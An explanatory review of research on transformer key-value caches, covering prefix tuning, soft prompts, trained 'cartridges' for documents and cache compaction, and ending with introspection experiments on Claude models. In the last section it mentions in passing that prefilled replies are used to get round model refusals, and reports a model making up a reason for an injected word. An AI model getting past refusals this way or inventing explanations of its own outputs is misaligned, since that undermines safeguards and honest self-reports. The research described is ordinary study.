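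The method was also tested as a way to give the model advice on solving problems. Qwen3's average score on university physics was 76.9% with added entries, 75.4% with the same kind of advice in the prompt and 73.9% with no advice. On HARDMath, a set of applied mathematics problems, advice in the prompt led to a higher score than added entries (67.3% against 63.8%), although the paper's abstract states the opposite.

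Liu, Zhang and colleagues also report that the added entries kept their influence better than a prompt did as opposing text accumulated. This is partly because the method divides attention by the average strength of the matches in each group of entries, not the total, so a longer conversation does not automatically take a larger share. In the Qwen3 version, the conversation's score is fixed at zero whatever its length.

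*Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* (Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that trains a second model, called a coprocessor, to produce the additional content. The coprocessor starts as a copy of the main model. It takes the main model's cache and a set of trainable tokens and produces vectors, which the main model processes as additional inputs after the prompt. Training adjusts only the coprocessor and the trainable tokens to improve the main model's predictions of the next 16 tokens. The resulting vectors depend on the prompt, whereas learned prefixes are the same for every text.

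With 64 such vectors, Gemma-2 2B improved from 21.4% to 31.4% on GSM8K and from 52.0% to 56.7% on MMLU. The vectors lowered perplexity by 3.9% for the next token but only 1.2% for the 32nd.

The original comparison did not control for the coprocessor's additional training data. In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and Qwen-3 0.6B and trained the comparison models on the same amount of text. Compared with continued training without a coprocessor, adding one lowered GPT-2's average accuracy across five general benchmarks by 2.7 points and raised Qwen-3's by 2.1.

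They then trained the models for mathematical reasoning and compared several designs on GSM8K:

| | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original coprocessor, main model frozen | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Coprocessor adds keys and values in every layer, main model frozen | 12.0% | 24.0% |
| Coprocessor and main model trained together | 31.5% | 38.6% |
| One model trained with additional learned tokens | 26.5% | 38.5% |

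Writing directly to every layer's cache gave no consistent advantage on this task. The single model did much better than either frozen design, but its training also changed its weights, so the comparison does not isolate the value of a separate coprocessor. The last two rows give a fairer comparison. There, the coprocessor has about twice as many trainable weights and scores 5 points higher in GPT-2, but almost no higher in Qwen-3.

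Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the coprocessor's vectors were largely redundant. After general training, the main directions in which one vector varied accounted for about 99% of another's variation. On an arithmetic puzzle, penalizing this overlap raised accuracy from 51.1% to 62.6% with 16 vectors. The same penalty did not systematically improve results on GSM8K, and it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

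## What can prefix tuning and soft prompts do with learned entries?

In prefix tuning, researchers use gradient descent to learn keys and values, whereas steering vectors come from keys and values that a model has computed from text. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the method as an alternative to fine-tuning that needs less storage. At the time, fine-tuning usually meant storing a new copy of all the model's weights for every task.

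### Training entries directly

A prefix is a small number of entries placed before the text, with a free key and a free value for every head in every layer. The model's weights stay frozen. If *x* is an input and *y* the desired output, training adjusts the prefix *P* to maximize

$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid P,\, x,\, y_{<t})$$

This is the usual fine-tuning objective, except that only *P* can change. For example, *x* might be a table with a restaurant's name, food and price, and *y* a sentence describing the restaurant. After training, the same prefix goes in front of every new table, and later tokens attend to it as if it were earlier text.

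Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. They therefore trained a smaller matrix together with an MLP that expands each row into a full set of keys and values. After training, they saved the MLP's output as the prefix and discarded the MLP.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights. For the first two datasets below, the prefix had about 250,000 numbers. One entry in this model has 2 × 24 layers × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers, so the whole prefix was only about five entries long. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts:

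| | All weights trained | Prefix trained |
|---|---|---|
| E2E (restaurants) | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| WebNLG, topics seen in training | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| WebNLG, new topics | 27.7 | 45.6 |
| DART (mixed topics) | 46.2 | 46.4 |

The large advantage on new topics shrank with the larger version of GPT-2, to 47.7 against 43.1. Prefixes also did better by an average of 2.9 BLEU with only 50 to 500 training examples. They did slightly worse at summarizing news articles, where the inputs were much longer and there was more training data.

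The position of the learned entries mattered a little. When Li and Liang placed them between the table and the description, the E2E score was at most 67.9. Entries placed there can affect only the description, whereas a prefix also changes the entries the model computes for the table.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is more restricted than a learned prefix because researchers train only a few input embeddings, and the frozen model computes the keys and values from them in every layer, as it would for words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant studied this method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). When Li and Liang trained only the embeddings, their best E2E score fell from 69.7 to 62.2. Soft prompts work better in larger models, but according to the guide *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), they matched full fine-tuning only at around 10 billion parameters.

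Every text prompt corresponds to a soft prompt whose vectors are word embeddings, and every soft prompt corresponds to a prefix whose entries the model could have computed. The reverse is not true, so learned entries need not match any text. For example, a learned value in the first layer can be any vector, but in a model with rotary encoding, a first-layer value computed from text depends only on the token, so each head can have at most one distinct value per token in the vocabulary.

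Learned embeddings can produce a wider range of outputs than real tokens can. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they trained a single embedding to use as the prompt instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs, without searching exhaustively.

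### What a prefix does inside a head

Suppose a later token has the query *q*. Let *S*_P be the sum of exp(*q* · *k*/√*d*) over the prefix entries and *S*_C the same sum over the text's entries. The softmax divides by the total of the two, so the head's new output is

$$o' = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j} v_j}{S_P + S_C}$$

where *s*ⱼ is the score of entry *j*. Without the prefix, the output *o* would be the second sum divided by *S*_C. With only the prefix, the output *o*_P would be the first sum divided by *S*_P. Substituting these gives

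$$o' = (1-g)\,o + g\,o_P, \qquad g = \frac{S_P}{S_P + S_C}$$

He, Ma and colleagues derived this identity in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021). The number *g* is the prefix's share of the attention weight, and it sets how much the old output and the prefix's own output each contribute to the result.

For example, suppose a head gives three words the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix then takes half the attention, so *g* = 0.5. The words' weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much weight as the second and six times as much as the third. If the words' values are 10, 0 and 0, the old output is 6. If the prefix's output is −2, the new output is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.

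Both *g* and *o*_P depend on the query, so a prefix can have a strong effect at one token and almost none at another. But a prefix with a single entry always pulls the output toward that entry's value.

### The limit that Petrov and colleagues found

Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix can't change a head's relative attention over the text. If a head at "tomato" attends to "salad" more than to any other word, no prefix can make it attend more to a different word in the text. The prefix can only reduce the attention on every word by the same factor and add a bias to the head's output. A longer prefix can in principle push the output in more directions, but in practice the way attention was divided among the prefix entries hardly varied with the input, so most of those directions went unused.

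Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and with them the pattern of attention. To show how this differs from prefix tuning, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, with 91% accuracy. Such a model attends to the smallest digits first, but descending order requires attending to the largest first. When they adapted the model to sort in descending order, accuracy was 85% with full fine-tuning and 0% with a trained prefix of one entry.

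Prefixes worked well when the model had already learned the necessary skills. Another small model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), but its input didn't indicate which task to do, so it performed one at random. A one-entry prefix for each task raised accuracy from about 25% to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a 12-entry prefix reached 93% accuracy on a new combination, sorting and then adding one, but only 1% on a task that required counting how often each number occurs.

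Petrov and colleagues infer that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining but may not be able to teach new ones. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion by treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. For some tasks, no prompt provides enough evidence, and the weights have to change. Loos and Eberle's cache swaps fit this pattern, because they transferred habits much better than new abilities. Loos and Eberle note that swapping a cache is a stronger intervention than adding a prefix, because it replaces the entries of the text itself.

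The counting task is less clear evidence for the limit on attention than it seems. Petrov and colleagues also trained a four-layer model with LoRA, using as many trainable parameters as a 12-entry prefix. LoRA reached 92% on counting, while the prefix reached 0%. They applied LoRA only to the MLPs, which left every query and key matrix unchanged. The task can therefore be learned without changing the attention matrices, so the limit on attention cannot fully explain why the prefix failed.

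### Why the limit holds only within one layer

The identity compares two outputs for the same query and text entries, and this comparison is exact in the first layer. The change in that layer's output then alters the second layer's queries, keys and values, as with cache steering.

Petrov and colleagues worked this out for a simplified model without MLPs or residual connections. Let the prefix have one entry with value *μ*, and let *H* be the product of the next layer's query and key matrices. Up to a constant, the score that token *i* gives to token *j* in that layer becomes

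$$(1-g_i)(1-g_j)\,o_i H o_j^{\top} + g_i(1-g_j)\,\mu H o_j^{\top} + (1-g_i)\,g_j\,o_i H \mu^{\top} + g_i g_j\,\mu H \mu^{\top}$$

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The second can favor some tokens over others. Suppose *g* is 0.5 everywhere, two tokens originally scored 2 and 1, and *μHo*ⱼᵀ is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. The first two terms then add up to 0.5 for the first token and 1.25 for the second. The other terms are equal for both tokens, so the second token now gets more attention than the first.

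A prefix can thus reorder attention from the second layer up. Petrov and colleagues argue that it is still weaker than fine-tuning, because each new term depends on the content of only one of the two tokens. The prefix can increase attention to certain tokens, but it can't change how *H* matches queries to keys.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs datasets that a single-layer transformer cannot memorize through prompt tuning. Each dataset contains two examples that share a token. By the gating identity, the prompt pulls both outputs toward the same point because the shared token has the same query in both examples. By contrast, Petrov and colleagues later proved that some transformers can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function if given the right prefix. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*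 (2025) notes that this proof constructs the model's weights and does not show that training would find such a prefix. Neither result establishes what a prefix can do in an ordinary pretrained model.

### Attention patterns or a trade-off?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, agree that prefix tuning does badly on modern models but dispute the reason. They compared the attention maps of LLaMA2-7B-Chat before and after prefix tuning, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the remaining weights, and found that the pattern over the text had changed considerably. The maps cover only the last layer and one example from each of two datasets, but they confirm that the limit within one layer does not carry over to a deep model, as Petrov and colleagues had said.

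Wang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the gate *g*. If the prefix is long compared with the text, *g* is large and the head loses information about the input. If the text is long, dilution makes *g* small and the prefix has little effect, although training can produce prefix keys that attract more than an equal share of the attention.

Their alternative removes the gate. It leaves the head's ordinary output alone and adds a term computed from the query:

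$$o' = o + \phi(q)\,M$$

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and *M* is a trained matrix. The method no longer uses cache entries at all. Wang and colleagues trained each method on one example per class and averaged the accuracy, in percent, over five rounds:

| | Prefix | LoRA | All weights | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, emotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, encyclopedia topics | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
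| LLaMA2-7B, dates | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, emotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, encyclopedia topics | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dates | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

These results count against the attention explanation. The new method cannot change relative attention within a layer either, yet it did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

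These results are weaker evidence for the trade-off. *M* not only removes the gate but also has about twice as many trainable parameters as the 32-entry prefix in LLaMA2-7B (16.9 million against 8.4 million). Wang and colleagues report only one learning rate, although Li and Liang had warned that prefixes are very sensitive to this setting. An accuracy of 5.6% is close to guessing among 28 emotions, so training may simply have failed. In another test, longer prefixes changed the model's internal vectors more, which is consistent with the trade-off, but no experiment measured how accuracy changes with the length of the text.

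Later results show that plain prefix tuning can work in models of this kind. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes of up to 1,024 entries on written reasoning. With a prefix, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 41.9% of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, more than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Its answers were 34% shorter than after full fine-tuning but still often ran to thousands of tokens, so a prefix can remain useful over a long text. On the harder AIME mathematics problems, the prefix left the untrained model's accuracy unchanged at about 13%, while training the weights lowered it to about 10%.

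Gupta and colleagues also trained a LLaMA-2 model on school mathematics, where a prefix needed 59% less data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy. Prefixes can therefore work in LLaMA-2, despite the poor results in the table. One obvious difference is that Wang and colleagues used only 6 to 28 training examples per round.

### Compared with adapters and LoRA

An adapter is a small trained network added to a frozen layer. Junxian He and colleagues show that a prefix has nearly the same form. The prefix's output, *o*_P, is what a two-layer network with one hidden unit per prefix entry would compute from the query. Each entry's key supplies the unit's input weights, and its value supplies the output weights. The main difference is that a prefix's gate also scales down the original output, while an adapter only adds to it.

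Junxian He and colleagues compared the methods on translation from English to Romanian. A prefix worked well with few parameters but gained little from more. With 30 entries per layer, it scored 35.2 BLEU, compared with 33.7 for an attention adapter with 30 hidden units. With 200 of each, both methods scored 35.6. Larger changes to the MLPs scored higher, at 37.2 for an adapter and 36.8 for LoRA, close to the 37.3 for full fine-tuning. A soft prompt scored 21.0.

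Gupta and colleagues compared their prefixes with LoRA applied only to the key and value matrices. LoRA on the MLPs might have done better.

They also prove that a prefix can be more expressive than LoRA, in a different sense from Petrov and colleagues'. They measure expressiveness by how many new directions each method can add to the values available to a head. A prefix of *m* entries can add up to *m*. LoRA changes values only through the text's own vectors, so it can add at most the smaller of its rank *r* and the number of independent vectors in the text. Neither method can add more directions than the text's values leave unused. In a head whose values have 128 numbers, 128 independent values leave none, so the prefix's advantage can disappear for long texts.

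The theorem may still matter in practice, because heads use many of their directions only weakly. In most heads, ordinary values lay mainly within less than half of the available dimensions, and typically 70–90% of the learned values' squared length fell outside those dimensions. Learned entries therefore differ from those of text in practice as well as in principle. This is consistent with the limit on attention, since a prefix can give a head new content without changing the head's relative attention to the words.

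LoRA usually starts with a change of zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that no prefix is neutral in this way. The exponentials in the softmax are always positive, so even an untrained prefix takes some attention from the text. This may be why starting values matter so much. With little training data, Li and Liang got much better results by starting from the entries of real words than from random vectors, even when the words were irrelevant, such as "elephant".

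Unlike LoRA's matrices, a prefix also generally cannot be merged into the head's weights. But keeping it separate lets a server process requests with different prefixes in one batch on the same model.

### Reading learned prompts as words

Soft prompts have the same form as word embeddings, so researchers hoped to read them by finding the nearest words. Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest to a learned vector usually had related meanings and sometimes included the task's labels. Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of them on nature and science, were often close to "science" and "technology". But the words did not form readable instructions.

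Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues showed in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can be arbitrary. They chose a text in advance and trained a soft prompt to perform a task while staying close to that text's words. The nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 94%, and accuracy was within 2% of the best soft prompt. A soft prompt can therefore perform one task while its nearest words seem to describe something unrelated. This problem got worse with larger models and longer prompts.

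With a later method, InSPEcT, Ramati and colleagues (2024) used the model itself to describe a soft prompt's task. They patched the soft prompt's internal vectors into a second prompt written to elicit the description. The result depends heavily on which layer the vectors come from and which layer they go into. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 such combinations, and most of them produce nonsense.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) made soft prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of language tasks and paired each with a written description of its task. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to produce the description from the vectors. In a separate set of classification tasks with five labels each, the fine-tuned model named 80% of the labels for prompts it had not seen.

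The researchers tested whether the descriptions were useful by giving them to the original model as ordinary prompts. They generated ten descriptions per task and kept the one that worked best on training examples. The descriptions scored 0.22 on a measure of overlap with the correct outputs, about 32% of the soft prompts' score of 0.70. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%. But human-written descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so much of the gap comes from the difference between describing a task and training a prompt for it, and even a perfect translation into a task description would not close it.

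Some of the translator's descriptions were fluent but wrong. For a prompt trained to rate sentences from "terrible" to "great", it described the task as sorting messages into invitations, retweets and information. A correct description identifies only the task, because the training descriptions did not include how a soft prompt makes the model solve it. The translator also works only for soft prompts trained on the same model. Full prefixes are even harder to read as words, because they have separate keys and values in every layer and no input embedding to compare with the vocabulary.

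## Can a small trained cache stand in for a long document?

Researchers can also train a prefix to supply a document's contents instead of a way of doing a task. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, train one for each document and call it a cartridge. Training takes far longer than prefill, but every later question about the document can use the same small cache. This suits texts that many people ask about, such as a company's annual report.

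### Self-study

A cartridge is a prefix of *p* entries. Eyuboglu and colleagues initialize it with the entries the model computes for the document's first *p* tokens. They keep the first entry fixed during training because it acts as an attention sink, and training was unstable when they let it vary.

The simplest way to train a cartridge is next-token prediction on the document. On financial filings, this let the model reproduce the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did badly on questions that required anything other than recitation. This training only rewards continuing the document in the document's exact wording, so it does not train the model to find facts in response to questions.

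The alternative, called self-study, has three steps:

1. The researchers put a chunk of the document, 512 to 4,096 tokens long, in the model's prompt.
2. Given a general instruction, such as to request a summary or ask a factual question, the model writes a message about the chunk. A second copy of the model answers it with the same chunk in view.
3. They train the cartridge so that the model's predictions for this exchange match those it makes with the chunk in view.

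If *c* is the chunk, *x* the exchange and *Z* the cartridge, training minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid c,\, x_{<i})\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid Z,\, x_{<i})\bigr)$$

where *D*_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. Suppose that with the chunk in view, the model gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.8 and "aspirin" 0.2, and then writes "ibuprofen". Next-token training would push the probability of "ibuprofen" toward 1, while this objective aims for 0.8 and 0.2. On a translation test, it scored about 33, compared with 24.9 for next-token training on the same exchanges. The variety of instructions also mattered, since using one kind instead of five lowered the score from 32.0 to 24.1.

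### Memory savings and a 484,000-token textbook

Eyuboglu and colleagues' cartridges matched the results of the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average across the benchmarks. They used up to 10 times less on LongHealth, which asks about fictional patient records, and up to 100 times less on QASPER, which asks about research papers. The smaller caches also let one processor serve more users at once, which raised its total output about 26-fold. Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors.

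In the translation test, MTOB, a model uses a textbook to translate Kalamang, a language with few written sources. The textbook has 484,000 tokens and the Llama model's context window holds only 128,000, but self-study uses just one chunk at a time. With a cartridge for the whole book, the model scored 11.0 points higher on chrF, a measure of overlap with reference translations, than with the first 130,000 tokens in its prompt, a weak baseline that leaves out most of the book. More impressively, the cartridge also matched the results of a 60,000-token version from which the benchmark's creators had removed irrelevant material by hand.

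Cartridges outperformed LoRA at the same memory size, by 4.5 points on MTOB at about 0.6 GB. The best LongHealth accuracy was 55.6% with a cartridge and 47.3% with LoRA. As LoRA's matrices grew, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while with cartridges it stayed between 54.3% and 54.7%. However, the paper's appendix gives LoRA's starting score as 60.0%. If that is close to the original model's accuracy, a cartridge of any size lowers accuracy on unrelated questions by about 5 points.

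Later work confirms that cartridges can interfere with unrelated questions. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) loaded cartridges into Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4 models and tested their general knowledge and instruction following. Both got worse, and the models more often credited their answers to the irrelevant document. The cartridge caused more interference than the full document did. Self-study contains only questions about the document, so it never penalizes a cartridge for drawing attention when the document is irrelevant.

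Laguna and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to make about 5% of the training data ordinary requests, on which the cartridge is trained to match the model's predictions without the document. The second is to compare each question with the cartridge's training questions and unload the cartridge if the question is too different from them. This check chose correctly more than 90% of the time for both related and unrelated questions.

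### Do keys route while values hold the document?

In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) compared cartridges at successive points in training and found that the values often rotated ten times as far as the keys. Diaz therefore proposed that the keys act as stable routers, which direct attention to entries, while the values hold most of the compressed document.

To test this, Diaz trained one cartridge on LongHealth and another on an unrelated text, either financial material or a research paper. Diaz then gave the LongHealth cartridge the other one's keys and asked 200 questions with five options each, so guessing would get about 40 right. The last row of the table is the overlap expected if the two sets of right answers were unrelated:

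| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the original keys | 76 | 60 | 71 |
| Right with the other keys | 68 | 57 | 57 |
| Right both times | 34 | 28 | 40 |
| Expected overlap by chance | 26 | 17 | 20 |

The number of right answers fell by only 3 to 14, but the answers changed a lot. In the two Llama models, fewer than half of the originally right answers stayed right. Some of the original right answers were probably lucky guesses, since accuracy was low throughout. Diaz trained these cartridges for far fewer steps than the best ones in the original work.

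The swap changed the keys only slightly, because both cartridges started from the cache entries for the same Wikipedia article and training barely changed their keys. The experiment shows that a cartridge can work without most of the changes training made to its keys, but not that it would work with keys from a cartridge that had a different starting point.

The shared article was about gradients, which have nothing to do with patients, so keys computed from an unrelated text can evidently serve as a starting point for finding medical facts. Eyuboglu and colleagues found something similar when they varied the starting entries on LongHealth. Accuracy was 29.9% starting from random vectors, 51.3% from the entries of an unrelated text and 55.3% from those of the document's opening. They changed the starting keys and values together, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.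 Training with the keys frozen, which Diaz suggests as future work, would be a more direct test.

Diaz also takes the results as support for Petrov and colleagues' limit on prefix tuning. But that limit concerns how a head divides its attention over the text, and it holds whether or not the prefix's keys change.

Keys and values also differ in ordinary caches, but the information they hold overlaps. *SD-Cache* (2026) found that values vary in more ways: in Qwen3-4B, capturing 90% of the variation within a document took 43 directions for a typical head's keys and 77 for its values. But when *LowRAM* (2026) trained a network to rebuild one part of the cache from another, rebuilding values from the same layer's keys preserved the model's performance best. Keys must therefore contain a good deal of information about the values.

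A cartridge's starting entries can also contribute directly to its answers. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, trained cartridges for individual LongHealth patients. Accuracy was 41.5% with no record, 48.7% with the untrained starting entries and 59.2% after training. Across 1,000 answers, training corrected 195 wrong ones and made 90 correct ones wrong, so it overwrote some usable content as it added more.

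### Combining cartridges

Someone with many documents could train a cartridge for each and load several together. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this with pairs of annual reports from AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, using questions that needed both reports. The model predicted the right answers better with both cartridges than with only one or with as much of the two reports as fit in its prompt. This shows that both cartridges contributed, but not that they worked as well as the full reports would, because neither comparison gave the model all the text.

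Larger numbers cause serious interference. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained cartridges for 20 LongHealth patients with Qwen3-8B, compressing each record 20 times. In joint training, a quarter of the examples included other patients' cartridges as distractors:

| Training | Only the right cartridge loaded | All 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Each cartridge separately | 73.6% | 26.0% |
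| Jointly, up to 10 at once | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Jointly, up to 20 at once | 79.0% | 77.8% |

Loading all 20 separately trained cartridges was worse than giving the model no record (37.5%). After joint training, the model found the right cartridge regardless of order. The facts about each patient stayed in that patient's cartridge, since with only some cartridges loaded, accuracy was 78–87% for patients whose cartridge was present and 27–31% for the others.

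Shepard found that part of the interference comes from repeated start markers. Every cartridge begins with its own copy of the start marker's entry, an attention sink that normally occurs once. With Llama-3.1-8B, loading eight separately trained cartridges lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, but removing the seven extra markers reduced the drop to 12.5 points. With two cartridges, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing all the markers, including the first, made the model choose the same option for all 160 questions.

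Hardalov and colleagues left the special tokens in place, so extra markers may also have contributed to the collapse in their results. Shepard also tried a form of joint training, in which 30% of a cartridge's practice conversations came from other patients' records, but eight cartridges still lost 22.5 points. Hardalov and colleagues instead loaded the other cartridges during training.

### Where compression costs accuracy

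Hardalov and colleagues trained a cartridge for each document in five collections and loaded the right one for each question. The scores, out of 100, were:

| | No text | Full text | 5× smaller | 20× smaller | 100× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (patient records) | 37.5 | 87.4 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
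| TechQA (technical support) | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| FinQA (earnings reports with tables) | 2.9 | 66.8 | 57.9 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

FinQA requires calculations with exact figures from tables, and it loses accuracy much faster than the others. The loss would probably be larger with the original self-study questions. Hardalov and colleagues found that those questions tended to cover the prose and miss the tables, so they had a larger model write more varied ones and drew more of them from longer documents. In a test on ten documents, these changes raised FinQA accuracy from 55.9% to 64.7% at the same cartridge size. For short documents, the highest compression setting saves less than its nominal ratio. The average FinQA cartridge at that setting had 17 entries for a report of about 1,000 tokens, a reduction of about 60 times.

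A single cartridge for all the LongHealth records was less accurate than the 20 jointly trained cartridges loaded at once (70.5% versus 77.8%), even though it had 20,000 entries and they had fewer than 12,000 in total.

Someone using a large collection doesn't know which cartridge will answer a question, so the researchers used an ordinary text search to choose. On LongHealth, the chosen cartridges scored 76.5% with an average of 566 entries, while search results supplied as text scored 75.4% with 9,860 tokens. On FinQA, even with cartridges at half the original size, accuracy was at most 52.8% when they were chosen by search, compared with 62.7% when the right one was loaded alone.

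Updating a cartridge also takes a lot of compute. Shepard added 13 patient records to a cartridge one at a time. Training only on each new record left accuracy at 37.5%, hardly better than the 35.0% without updates. Mixing in half of the earlier training data raised it to 51.8%, but each update then took about half as much compute as training from scratch.

Putting a correction in the prompt takes less compute but is less reliable. When a saved cache held an outdated fact, Llama-3.1-8B used a single correction on about a third of questions that required two facts. That share rose to more than 90% when the correction repeated the question it answered, but the model adopted false corrections worded this way almost as often.

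### Compaction without long training

Several methods try to avoid spending hours training a cache. In 2023, Mu and colleagues introduced gist tokens, special tokens whose cache entries replace those of a longer prompt. New prompts need no extra training, but as Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, the method requires training the model itself to produce gist tokens.

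Zweiger and colleagues instead calculate a small cache directly for an unmodified model. They first collect typical queries, mostly by having the model process the document again as if repeating it. For each head, they choose *t* of the document's *T* keys and give each chosen key *k′* an adjustable bias β, so that for these queries

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{q\cdot k'_j/\sqrt d\,+\,\beta_j}$$

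These sums determine how much attention the document gets compared with the rest of the text. Without the bias, a smaller cache would usually get too little attention. If one key replaces 50 similar ones, for example, its bias should be ln 50, or about 3.9. The method then uses ordinary least squares to find the values that best reproduce the head's original output.

On a 60,000-token text, the fastest version took about 15 seconds and the most accurate about 12 minutes. At 50 times compression on QuALITY, the method was more accurate than cartridges and about 100 times faster, although longer training might have improved the cartridges. At 100 times compression on LongHealth, cartridges did better. The method keeps original keys and recalculates only the values and biases. Its success fits Diaz's idea that most of the fitting can be done in the values, although its keys come from the document,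 unlike those in Diaz's swap.

Another option is to train a separate network once and use it for every document. In *Still*, O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues (2026) at the inference company Baseten trained a small network for each layer that turns a full cache into a compact one in a single pass. For Qwen3-4B, these networks have about 1% as many parameters as the model. On texts of 256,000 tokens, with the cache compressed 100-fold, accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 55% for the full cache and 22% without the text. The compact cache therefore preserved a little over half of the benefit of having the text.

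Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Latent Compaction with Test-Time Training*) still train a cache for each document, but start from carefully chosen original entries. They train the cache to match first the full cache's attention outputs, then the model's predictions. On one RULER test at 32 times compression, this gave 96.7% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for an eviction method. They also asked the model for numbers from a phone book, where no entry helps to predict another. Accuracy averaged 80.7% at 16 times compression but was close to zero at 64 times with every method they tried.

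## Can a model report on its own earlier internal states?

Researchers ask a model with a cartridge for facts from a document. They have also asked models about the history of the cache itself, such as whether a reply was the one the model had been about to write, or whether someone altered its internal vectors earlier in the conversation.

In principle, the cache makes such reports possible, because an entry can hold more than which word its token is. For example, the upper-layer entries for the last token of a prompt hold much of the model's prediction for the first word of its reply. At a later token, the model can attend to those entries and compare the prediction with the word that followed. This access is incomplete, partly because each layer computes keys and values from the vector it receives, before updating it, so the last layer's output never enters the cache. Also, a later token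 can read an entry from layer 40 only in its own layer 40, so only the layers above can turn that information into an answer.

A model might report its earlier states accurately by working from the words alone, so an accurate report does not show that it reads those states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in a task designed by Ji-An and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B was given descriptions of actions with labels computed from its own hidden states, then had to predict the labels of new descriptions. In one version, a simple classifier given only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model. In another, where the labels had no connection with the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label. Researchers therefore change the internal vectors while keeping the text the same, so that the words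 alone cannot give the answer.

### Disowning a prefilled reply

Some chat systems let a user write the beginning of the model's reply. This text is called a prefill, which is unrelated to the prompt-processing phase of the same name. People sometimes use prefills to get around a model's refusals. Models often treat the inserted words as a mistake.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their earlier internal states. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically said it was an accident.

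Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the residual stream at the sentence's tokens, before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often, but only when the vector was added at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. In some answers, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

The experiment used 50 sentence-word pairs and several controls. Lindsey injected vectors for unrelated words to check that the injected concept had to match the reply. Injecting the matching concept after the reply, at the question's tokens, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

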